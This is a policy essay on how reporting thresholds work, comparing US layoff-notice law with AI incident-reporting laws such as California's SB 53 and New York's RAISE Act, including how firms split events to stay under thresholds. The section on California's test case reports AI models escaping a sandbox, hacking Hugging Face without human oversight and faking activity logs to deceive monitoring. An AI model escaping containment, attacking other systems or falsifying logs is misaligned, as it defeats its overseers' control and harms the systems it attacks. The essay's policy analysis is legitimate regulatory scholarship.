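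Even without the one-third rule, the Act would not have covered all 3,210 of these layoffs. The Bureau counted each event only once, so the 3,210 include some that would also have met an exemption. Among the layoffs that passed the one-third rule and the tests above it in the table, 62 percent were exempt, mostly as seasonal work. If the same share of the 3,210 were exempt, about 1,220 more layoffs would have required notice without the rule, and coverage of layoffs would have risen from 13 to 31 percent. The real increase would probably have been larger, since seasonal layoffs tend to empty a workplace and so pass the one-third rule more often than others.

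A proportional threshold would work even worse in an AI law. If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harms 10,000 of them, it has harmed 0.002 percent. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a better rule for reporting technical failures at financial firms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes one criterion as a failure that affects more than 10 percent of users or more than 100,000 clients. Because either threshold is enough, the criterion covers serious failures at small firms through the percentage and at large firms through the number. Below 500 job losses, the WARN Act requires both a minimum number and a minimum proportion, so the proportion can only exclude events.

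### The legal definitions of an AI incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of four events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
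- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

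The first three kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has been harmed and that the developer connects the harm to the model or to the theft of its weights. Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been hurt. Legislators left this gap knowingly, as a concession to the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis from the week of the final votes, the bill's sponsors met their concerns partly by narrowing some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

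New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the governor signed in December 2025 defined reportable safety incidents to include any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. That would have covered many near misses, but the governor signed on condition that the legislature amend the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a reported threat to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and a compromise that replaced much of the bill's text. The compromise brought California's definition of an incident into New York's law. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

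New York and Illinois require less certainty than California. A California developer must report an incident it has discovered. A New York developer must also report when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same standard in Illinois. This standard makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by investigating indefinitely. It doesn't make milder events reportable, so a New York developer whose model escaped but hurt nobody will usually have nothing to report, even if it is certain of what happened.

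The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The Act sets no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough, but disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. The causal test is also easier to meet than California's, because Article 73 requires a report once the provider finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident.

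| Trigger | Must harm have happened? | Link to the AI system | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: weights accessed or stolen | Yes, death or injury | The access must result in the harm | No |
| California: catastrophic harm | Yes, more than 50 people or $1 billion | The model must materially contribute | No |
| California: loss of control | Yes, death or injury | The loss of control must cause it | No |
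| California: deception of the developer | No | The model must be the deceiver | Some |
| New York as first signed | No | The event must show increased risk | Yes |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes, except for some breaches of rights | Direct or indirect, reasonable likelihood | No |

The WARN Act is simpler because employers do not have to prove what caused a layoff, and they give notice before it happens. Whether they should say that AI caused it is a separate question. Most AI incident laws require a report only after the harm has occurred, even though one of their purposes is to help authorities contain a danger.

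Gomez and colleagues explain why requiring a report only after harm occurs is particularly awkward for AI. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied its weights, but it would not see the resulting injury. The people who could see the injury would not know about the model. If a report is required only when both the model's involvement and the injury are present, there might be nobody who knows that one is due.

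### Who must report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to exceed the law's computing threshold, and computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward that threshold. The law's $500 million revenue cutoff applies only to additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. According to the Assembly committee, legislators raised that cutoff from $100 million and removed models below the computing threshold from the bill. Developers of smaller models may report incidents but do not have to.

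The Paypers says New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report incidents, while Davis Wright Tremaine says the duty falls on frontier developers. In the EU, the duty on providers of high-risk systems depends on what the system is for, so it applies to small companies too. A separate EU duty covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The EU presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure.

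The WARN Act's size limit does not seem to exclude many large layoffs. The Bureau found only 365 events at workplaces known to have fewer than 100 workers, because a small employer can't lay off hundreds of people. The size of an organisation doesn't limit the harm its AI can cause in the same way, since a small company can adapt a powerful model that someone else has released and sell it to millions of people. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may call for further legislation.

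To keep SB 53's size limits current, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could lead to more companies being required to report while almost none of their incidents are reportable.

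### California's first test case

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said the attacker was a group of its own models, which it had been testing. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Pho that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

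Most of the definition did not apply. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody was killed or hurt. The models did evade their developer's control and carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, as the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but nobody has suggested that the damage came near its $1 billion threshold.

It is harder to say whether the deception clause applied. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Pho. That looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI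 had designed this one to measure hacking. The state could still argue that the faked logs did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, or that the test invited any trick that would help the models succeed. In the remarks that Pho quotes, neither Snow nor the office said which condition for reporting was not met. Until the state does, a developer whose model fakes its logs can cite this case as a reason not to file a report.

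State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. That is plausible, because SB 1047 counted an event as an incident if it increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm occurred. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

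In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen the newer law, SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). This is unusual evidence for a wider reporting trigger because it comes from a company that would have to file the reports. But a company may find it easier to support a reporting duty after its own incident has become public, when its competitors have more left to disclose.

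OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the hack is a weak reason to think the state did not need a report, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could not have kept all of it quiet. Other incidents came out more slowly. In early September, Pho notes, Reuters tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that event either. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can produce far more detail than an incident report, but the state can only issue one about an event it has heard of.

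Newsom's September 18 order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency then drew up recommendations with four outside experts and Cal OES. The agency's November report proposes wider incident reporting, independent safety testing, and a state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's press release. The legislature would still have to choose a new definition of an incident, and New York's original wording is one obvious candidate.

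### Trying out criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

A reporting trigger based on actual harm can exclude near misses, as one of the alerts shows. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. The event met their separate criterion for near misses but would not have met a test of actual severity.

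Only one of the five escalated incidents, a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, triggered immediate escalation by itself. The other four depended at least partly on a criterion that groups related events together. For example, the image generator of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent per hour at its peak. Each image might rate a 2 or 3, and Gomez and colleagues put the whole pattern at 4 to 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding such events together. (Companies can also exploit the lack of such a rule by splitting an event on purpose.)

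These results are good evidence that definitions fail in particular ways, but they don't show how often, so they can't be treated as a detection rate for the existing laws. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten incidents, and their criticisms of SB 53 and the EU AI Act come from reading the texts. They picked the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, and no independent panel decided beforehand which ones deserved escalation. Some ratings also depended heavily on judgement. By the scale's numerical descriptions, the Grok images did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, but the researchers escalated them for severity after considering them as a group. Another team might have scored them differently, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge.

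It also exposed a kind of harm that no incident trigger handles well. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no start date and no single event to report, so the developer would have to report it permanently if it counted as an incident, and nobody would report it otherwise. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate regularly and raising an alarm when it rises unusually far above its normal level. In the terms used here, that is an impact report. It would first need an agreed definition of the harm, because each company now measures something slightly different.

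### Whether a low threshold would flood regulators

Experience with the WARN Act provides some evidence against the usual objection to a wider trigger, which is that regulators would be overwhelmed by trivial reports and miss the important ones. States received far more notices in 2001 than the law seemed to require, but GAO did not find that the extra notices got in the way. Officials in some states said they used them to send help to workers whose layoffs the Act did not cover.

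However, states never received very many notices. Spread over 50 states and the District of Columbia, 5,349 notices come to about two per week for each office. Offices also respond to each notice in much the same way, by contacting the employer and offering the workers help finding a job. An AI incident report, by contrast, may take a specialist days to understand. States' ability to cope with WARN notices is therefore weak evidence that an AI regulator could cope with thousands of near-miss reports.

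A developer could realistically have thousands of events to report. If it ran 1,000 evaluations a year and saw unauthorised actions at the UK AI Security Institute's rate of nineteen in ten runs, it would have 1,900 to report. A law that covered every near miss would need a way to sort them, and Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the main decisions California still has to make.

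California's rules for self-driving cars show that a low reporting threshold can produce reliable data. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report its collisions, and the state also records how many miles the vehicles drive. This gives a reliable rate of collisions per mile, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage, contained only 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles over more than ten years. It had none for 57 percent of the months, and incidents entered it an average of 170 days late. Those entries alone can't show whether the cars were becoming safer.

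Reports of minor collisions are useful because a collision is easy to recognise and the state knows how many miles were driven. Neither is true yet of AI agents. To compare rates across companies, a regulator would have to define an unauthorised action as clearly as a collision and collect figures on how much each company runs its agents. Without those figures, more reports might only mean that a company had tested its agents more.

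### Single, tiered and suspicion-based triggers

A rule with a single trigger requires a full report on any event above a threshold and no report on events below it. The WARN Act and SB 53 both work this way, so much depends on how the threshold is defined. Lawyers on both sides of WARN Act cases told GAO that they found the threshold definitions hard to apply. GAO suggested that Congress simplify the calculation, but Congress never did. A single threshold is also hard to set. If it is low, companies must write full reports about trivial events, and if it is high, the regulator hears nothing until the harm is severe.

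A tiered trigger requires little reporting for minor events and more for serious ones. A developer might send a few lines about any unauthorised action outside its own systems, and a full report only if the action caused damage. This addresses much of the worry about officials receiving too many reports, since an official can scan hundreds of short entries for patterns. A short first report also suits what developers know at the time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the number of people harmed, or whether anyone can undo the damage, may be hard to judge when a report is due, and suggest making such details optional or leaving them for a follow-up. SB 53 already allows a developer to amend a report after filing it, though only for events that meet the full definition. Each tier adds another threshold to argue about, so a legislature should have few of them.

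A suspicion-based trigger requires a report when a company thinks something serious may happen. The clearest example is South Korea's 2026 guidelines on AI in the financial sector. As Schwab and colleagues describe them, financial companies should report immediately to their supervisor when an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". The guidelines are voluntary, with no fixed deadline and no penalty, so they show that such a rule can be written but not that companies would follow it.

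Schwab and colleagues contrast the Korean wording with the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. The code defines near misses, but a near miss matters only when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially undermined the developer's case that the model is safe enough. They think the Korean wording requires no such judgement by the company. That seems too generous, because a bank still has to decide whether a problem might become systemic, and a bank that prefers not to report can usually persuade itself that the problem won't.

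For this reason, triggers should depend as far as possible on facts the company can observe. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues base their criterion for immediate escalation on that rule. A similar list for AI could include the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and a model's falsification of logs. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face hack under such a list without estimating damage or predicting a catastrophe. However, a list covers only what its drafters thought of. SB 53's yearly review considers which companies must report, and it could keep the list up to date if the legislature extended it to which events they must report.

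## Splitting events and staying below the threshold

A threshold gives an organisation a reason to keep an event small, or to make it look small. An employer that wants to dismiss 60 people but avoid giving notice under the WARN Act could dismiss only 49, dismiss 30 now and 30 later, divide the cuts between two workplaces, or spread them over two companies that it owns. Eleven people keep their jobs in the first case, but in the other three all 60 lose theirs without warning.

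Legislators can counter those three methods with an aggregation rule, which adds up separate events before comparing the total with the threshold. The WARN Act has a fairly strong rule for layoffs spread over time, but it is much weaker on layoffs split across sites, and courts disagree about layoffs split across companies. California's SB 53 has no aggregation rule for incidents.

### Layoffs spread over time

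The WARN regulations in the eCFR require an employer to count job losses over two periods. The employer first adds up all the losses at a site within any 30 days. If they don't reach the threshold, it adds up those within any 90 days. Each time, it has to include both the layoffs it has carried out and the ones it plans.

GAO illustrated the 90-day rule with a company of 150 employees. If the company lays off 20 workers three times within 90 days, each layoff is below 50, but the total is 60, or 40 percent of the workforce, so the company owes notice to all 60. If it instead lays off 20, then 20, then 60, it owes notice only to the last 60.

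The second result follows from the wording of the U.S. Code's *Notice required before plant closings and mass layoffs* (2021), which adds together only groups that are each below the minimum. The group of 60 is large enough to count by itself, so it drops out of the sum, and the two remaining groups come to only 40. The company dismisses 100 people in this example and 60 in the first, yet it has to notify the same number. (GAO presumably had in mind layoffs more than 30 days apart, since the 30-day count would otherwise have combined them.)

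An employer can avoid the 90-day count by proving that the layoffs had "separate and distinct actions and causes" and were not an attempt to evade the law. Putting the burden of proof on the employer makes sense because workers rarely see the records that explain a company's decisions. A factory would have a good case if it cut 30 jobs after losing a customer and 30 more two months later after a fire, but not if it made both cuts to meet one savings target.

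Workers still have to find out about the other layoffs. In a lawsuit against Vanderbilt University, the claim of 194 dismissed employees depended on how the university had treated 279 other people, who had neither joined the lawsuit nor complained, according to the Employment Law Report, a law firm's blog. Judges may also need a lot of detail. GAO lists a 1998 case in which a New Jersey court wanted more facts before deciding whether to combine two groups. In another case it lists, from 2000, a federal appeals court agreed that two groups dismissed by a Louisiana hospital belonged together, which brought the total to at least 50.

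The 90-day rule also discourages splitting because the company must keep paying workers while it waits to dismiss them. Suppose the company of 150 wants to dismiss 147 people. If it gives notice, it pays each of them for another 60 days. It could avoid giving notice by dismissing 49 immediately, 49 after 91 days and 49 after 182 days, but then it would pay them for another 91 days on average. It would do better to give notice, assuming people work equally well in both cases. Under a 30-day rule, the company could space the three waves 31 days apart, and the average wait would fall to 31 days. Splitting can still save money under the 90-day rule. A company that dismisses 98 people in two equal waves, 91 days apart, pays them for about 46 days on average instead of 60.

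### Separate sites and separate companies

The WARN Act counts job losses site by site, so even the 90-day rule does not add up layoffs across a whole company. Under the regulations, buildings on one campus are normally a single site. Buildings that don't share a campus can also count as one site if they are reasonably close together, serve the same purpose, and share staff and equipment. For example, several warehouses in an area may be one site if the employer rotates the same workers among them. Two assembly plants on opposite sides of a town, with different workers, are separate sites.

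A federal appeals court called geographic proximity "the touchstone" of this test. In one case on GAO's list, a bankruptcy court refused to combine a mortgage company's layoffs at different sites in Philadelphia, and there was too little evidence that any one site had lost 50 workers.

Counting layoffs by site suits one purpose of the Act, which is to warn a town about a large local loss of jobs, but it works much less well for a company whose staff work from home. Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026) points out that the Act does not mention remote workers. The regulations count people who travel or work away from the employer's premises at their home base, the site their work is assigned from, or the site they report to. Courts have to apply that wording to someone who works from home in another state.

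An employer might also divide its workforce between companies. A business with 150 employees could put 75 in each of two subsidiaries, both below the Act's 100-worker minimum. The regulations list five factors for deciding whether related companies are one employer: common ownership, common directors or officers, actual control of one company by the other, shared personnel policies, and dependence of one company's operations on the other's. They don't set a minimum number of factors or rank them by importance.

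GAO found that some courts used these five factors, while others combined them with an older four-factor test or state law, and the outcomes were inconsistent. In a 2001 Montana case, the court treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single business, which put them above 100 employees.

Workers who win that argument can still lose on whether their workplaces count as one site. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a case about three mines in which the court treated sister companies as one employer, but then had to consider separately whether the mines were one site.

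Employers can also keep the count down by using contractors. Under the regulations, workers employed and paid by another company are not "affected employees" of the business where they work. A warehouse operator that ends a contract with a staffing agency may therefore remove 80 people from the building without dismissing any of its own employees.

### Evidence of manipulation

Lawyers for both employers and employees told GAO that some employers manipulated their numbers around the one-third rule or laid workers off in waves so that no 90-day period reached the threshold. Because both sides described this, it is more believable than a complaint from one side. But lawyers mostly see disputes, so their accounts can't show how many employers do this. GAO did not measure it, and no direct estimate for the WARN Act seems to exist.

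The data GAO used are also poorly suited to finding one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' records start at 50 benefit claims, so they leave out the layoffs of 45 or 49 people that a researcher would most want to see. The Bureau knew the size of most workplaces, so its data could in principle show whether an unusual number of layoffs fell just below a third of the workforce, but GAO reported only how many fell below a third at all.

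An unusually large number of events just below a threshold is called bunching. To measure it, a researcher counts the layoffs of each size. Large layoffs are rarer than small ones, so the counts should fall gradually as size increases. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, extends it across the threshold, and compares its predictions with the actual counts there. If the curve predicts 100 layoffs of 180 to 199 workers and there were 130, the excess is 30 percent. If employers have trimmed larger layoffs, there should also be fewer than predicted just above the 200-worker threshold.

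Economists use the same idea to estimate what a rule costs firms, assuming that firms go to more trouble to avoid expensive rules. *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (2020), by Amrit Amirapu and Michael Gechter, combined distortions in the sizes of Indian firms with a mathematical model of how firms choose their size. It estimated that a set of labour regulations raised the cost of each unit of labour by 35 percent.

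Ontario's law suits this method because the notice period increases in steps. The Government of Ontario's *Termination and Severance of Employment* (2001) requires at least 8 weeks' notice for 50 to 199 dismissals, 12 weeks for 200 to 499, and 16 weeks for 500 or more. An employer that dismisses 200 people instead of 199 must give each of them four more weeks' notice, which raises the total it owes from 1,592 weeks to 2,400. The count covers any rolling four-week period and generally includes all of the employer's locations in one municipality, according to another article by Ogletree Deakins.

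Morris's *Estimating the Cost of Advance Notice for Firms Conducting Mass Layoffs* reports about 30 percent more layoffs just below the threshold of 200 than expected, and concludes that firms manipulate the size of layoffs to avoid the longer notice. This is the most direct evidence of threshold avoidance in a layoff notice law, but it is early. Morris lists the paper as work in progress, and the published abstract gives neither a margin of error nor the range of sizes that counts as "just below". The Upjohn Institute's *Strategic Firm Behavior and Worker Outcomes under Advance Notice Regulations* calls the evidence preliminary and describes a grant for what appears to be the same project, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding.

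The excess also doesn't show what happened to the workers left out to keep a layoff below the threshold. An employer that planned to dismiss 210 workers and stopped at 199 may have kept the other 11, in which case the threshold saved their jobs, or it may have dismissed them five weeks later, in which case the threshold only delayed the loss.

We also can't apply the 30 percent to the WARN Act. An employer has reason to keep a layoff below the threshold only if it intends to obey the law or expects trouble for breaking it. In GAO's data, employers gave no notice of most layoffs that appeared to require it, so many may have had little reason to stop at 49 people when they could dismiss 60 without notice. A law that employers often ignore could produce less bunching than one they take seriously.

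### Avoidance without bunching in India

Indian manufacturing plants with 100 or more full-time workers traditionally needed government permission to lay off even one of them, a much heavier burden than giving notice. Yet Indian plants do not cluster just below 100 workers the way French firms cluster just below 50, the size at which several labour rules begin. One might conclude that the Indian law had little effect.

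Padmakumar (2022) tested this in *Small by Choice*. Starting in 2014, several Indian states raised the threshold from 100 workers to 300, in different years. Padmakumar followed plants through annual surveys and compared those in states that had changed the rule with those in states that had not. After the change, plants with about 20 to 100 full-time workers became 5 percentage points more likely to exceed 100 by the next year, while plants with about 160 to 300 became 5 percentage points less likely to exceed 300.

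Padmakumar found no significant change at sizes where the law had no threshold, and no sign of the effect before the reform. A general improvement in the economy would not easily explain this pattern, because it would have helped plants grow past 300 as well as past 100. Plants near the old threshold also came to rely less on contract workers, whom the law did not count, while plants near the new threshold came to rely on them more.

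Padmakumar attributes the missing pile-up to slow hiring. Finding workers takes effort, and some existing workers leave, so a plant can't easily stay at exactly 99, and doing so may not be worth the cost of constantly replacing people. Instead, plants recruit less as they approach the threshold. This spreads the effect over many sizes, so a chart of plant sizes looks smooth even though the law is slowing growth.

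Padmakumar studied the size of workforces, but employers can choose the size of a layoff much more precisely, so bunching is a better test for layoffs than for plants. It can still miss a good deal. An employer that dismisses 15 people a month never exceeds 45 in any 90 days, and its dismissals would appear in the data as layoffs of 15, far below the threshold.

### Counting across a state or a company

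New Jersey counts job losses together over a wider area than the federal Act does. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning certain plant closings, transfers, and mass layoffs*, which the governor approved in 2020, provides that an establishment may be "a group of locations, including any facilities located in this State". The changes took effect on April 10, 2023, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development. LSNJLAW, a legal information site, explains that layoffs throughout the state now count toward the threshold of 50. If a chain dismissed 10 people at each of five New Jersey shops, it would have to give notice, even though no single shop came close to 50.

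That reading is not certain. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that some argue for a narrower one because the definition of a mass layoff still refers to workers "at or reporting to the establishment". New Jersey kept the 90-day count and made the employer prove that the causes were separate. It also defined "employer" to include the company's owners and whoever makes the decision that leads to the layoff, which makes it harder for them to avoid responsibility by acting through a subsidiary.

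Washington State also counts job losses across sites, but it has no 90-day aggregation rule, according to Fenwick's *New Washington Mini-WARN Act for Mass Layoffs and Business Site Closures*. This makes it harder for an employer to stay below the threshold by splitting a layoff between towns, but the employer can do so more easily by spreading the layoff over time. For example, it could dismiss 49 people every 31 days without reaching the state's threshold, though the federal 90-day rule would still apply to cuts at one site.

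A bill in Congress, the *Fair Warning Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would count job losses nationwide. A mass layoff would be a loss of 10 or more jobs at one site, or 250 or more across the company, within 90 days. Closing a site would require notice if at least 5 people lost their jobs within 30 days. Remote workers would count toward a site if, for example, they reported to a manager there. The bill would cover employers with at least 50 workers, including part-timers, or an annual payroll of at least $2 million. Its sponsors introduced it on October 14, 2025, and the House referred it to a committee, but it has not become law.

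| | Job losses that count as a mass layoff | Counted across | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARN Act | 50, if also a third of the workforce, or 500 | One site | 30 days, or 90 unless causes are separate |
| New Jersey | 50 | Arguably the whole state | 30 days, or 90 unless causes are separate |
| Washington | 50 | More than one site | 30 days |
| Fair Warning Act (bill) | 10 | One site | 90 days |
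| Fair Warning Act (bill) | 250 | The whole company | 90 days |

For related companies, the bill largely writes the five factors in the regulations into statute. It adds that courts should give substantial weight to which company was responsible for the decision not to give notice. This is sensible because companies can easily rearrange their ownership structure, but someone still made that decision. The bill also keeps the separate-causes defence for layoffs at one site, but its wording doesn't extend the defence to the company-wide count.

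Even under this bill, a chain could dismiss 9 people at each of 27 shops, 243 in all, and stay below both thresholds. But it would have to plan much more carefully than under the present Act, which lets the same chain dismiss 49 people at each shop without notice. Nobody has yet shown how much notice a wider count produces. Malik and Rabier's data on state laws end before New Jersey's new count took effect.

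### Splitting an AI incident on paper

To split a layoff, an employer has to do something differently, such as keeping people on the payroll for another three months, but an AI company can split an incident just by recording it as several. If 30 customers complain about the same fault, its support staff may open 30 tickets out of routine. The company's records then show 30 incidents with one victim each, even though nobody meant to evade a law. Because this kind of splitting takes no extra effort, AI reporting laws need aggregation rules even more than layoff laws do.

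No study has yet shown AI developers splitting incidents to avoid reporting them. The laws are very new, and most of the evidence would be inside the companies.

SB 53 leaves room for splitting events because its thresholds for catastrophic risk apply to "a single incident". Suppose a frontier model, acting without human oversight, attacked 40 companies one after another and did $30 million of damage to each. The total would be $1.2 billion, above the law's $1 billion threshold, but the developer could argue that there had been 40 incidents, each far below it. A regulator might disagree, but only if it knew about the attacks.

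The number of companies involved makes counting harder. A single model may run inside the products of hundreds of deployers, the companies that offer it to their own customers. Each deployer sees harm only among its own users, much as a shop manager sees only the layoffs at one shop. A count across deployers, the equivalent of New Jersey's statewide count, requires someone to collect the cases. The developer is best placed to do this, but only if deployers tell it about harms too small to report individually.

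### Thirty linked harms

Suppose six online clinics use the same model to answer questions about medicines. The developer releases a faulty update that sometimes makes the model recommend the wrong dose. Over the next 60 days, one patient falls ill every two days after following its advice, for a total of 30 patients, five at each clinic. All of them recover. Suppose also that the law requires the developer to report any incident that makes at least 10 people ill.

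| What counts as one incident | Largest incident | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Each illness | 1 person | No |
| All illnesses at one clinic | 5 people | No |
| All illnesses linked to one model version within 90 days | 30 people | Yes, from day 20 |

The developer never has to report unless there is an aggregation rule, which would require a report on day 20, when the tenth patient falls ill. Twenty patients are still well at that point, so a quick correction could spare most of them.

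The developer could still try to prove that the causes were separate. It would still have to report if it showed that five patients had misread a correct answer, because 25 illnesses would remain, but not if it showed that all 30 had unrelated causes. The WARN Act likewise groups layoffs by site and date, which are easy to check, and makes the employer prove any claim that the causes were different. A law that combined only harms "with a common cause" would be weaker, because the developer could decide that there was no common cause and file nothing.

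An AI law should depart from the rest of the WARN Act's rule by requiring the report to include every linked case once any part of the group is reportable. If one clinic had 22 of the sick patients and the other five had eight between them, a developer following the Act's wording would report the 22 and leave out the eight, just as the company in GAO's second example leaves out 40 workers.

The 90-day limit also suits AI incidents poorly. If the same 30 patients fell ill ten days apart, no 90-day period would contain more than nine of them, and the developer would never have to report. An employer that spreads out a layoff has to pay wages while it waits, but a developer with a slow-acting fault has no such cost. The law could instead count harms from the release of the model version. But a very popular model would eventually reach almost any fixed number, so a longer count would need a higher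 threshold or a comparison with the normal rate of such harms.

An aggregation rule also can't make up for a very high threshold. Even if SB 53 had such a rule, 30 brief illnesses would fall far short of its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Affiliates, revenue and computing limits

AI companies could also try to stay below the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers. SB 53 prevents this fairly well for revenue. Its $500 million threshold for large frontier developers applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. A developer can't escape the additional duties by moving sales to a subsidiary. This test is simpler than the WARN Act's five factors because it depends only on control, though lawyers can still argue about who controls a company.

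The law is less clear about computing power split between companies. Later fine-tuning counts toward the law's limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a sister company continues the training with another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total exceeds the limit, although neither company has exceeded it alone. Legislators could remove the doubt by counting all the computing that has gone into a model, whoever supplied it.

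There are too few models near 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a regulator to reliably detect bunching just below that limit. If it expected 10 models there and found 13, the excess could easily be due to chance. Developers might also respond as Indian plants did, by increasing their computing more slowly as they approached the limit, which would leave no bunching to find. With so few developers near the limit, a regulator would learn more by checking each one's computing records.

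## Exemptions and payments that replace notice

An employer whose layoff far exceeds the WARN Act's thresholds may still have lawful ways to avoid giving 60 days' notice. The Act permits shorter notice on three grounds, and courts have let workers give up their right to notice in exchange for money. AI reporting laws have exemptions too, and AI companies can pay the people they harm. The harm to the public from these arrangements depends largely on whether the authorities still find out what happened.

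### Three grounds for shorter notice

The Labor Department's regulations, *20 CFR Part 639* (2023), explain when each exception applies. To use the "faltering company" exception, an employer must have been actively seeking money or business when notice was due, with a realistic chance of getting enough to keep the site open for a reasonable time. It must also have had good reason to believe that giving notice would scare off the lender or customer. The exception covers closings but not layoffs, and a company with cash elsewhere can't claim it based on the finances of one plant alone.

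The "unforeseeable business circumstances" exception covers both closings and layoffs if the employer could not reasonably have foreseen the cause 60 days earlier. Examples include a main client's sudden cancellation of a contract or a strike at a major supplier. GAO found that employers who gave short notice in 2001 relied on this exception more than any other. The third exception covers closings and layoffs caused directly by a natural disaster, such as a flood.

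An employer that uses any of these exceptions must still give workers and the authorities as much notice as it can, even if that means telling them after the layoff, and must briefly explain why the notice is short. If workers sue, the employer has to prove that the exception applied. In a 1998 Mississippi case on GAO's list, the court accepted that unforeseen events could have justified a shorter notice period, but the employer had still broken the law because it had given no notice and no explanation.

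The faltering company exception exists because giving notice of a closing can help cause it. The American Bankruptcy Institute points out that notice can drive away customers and workers, and so bankrupt a company that might otherwise have survived. If a company with six weeks' cash is close to a deal with an investor, a public warning could stop the deal, and workers would lose jobs it would have saved.

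### How far "unforeseeable" stretches

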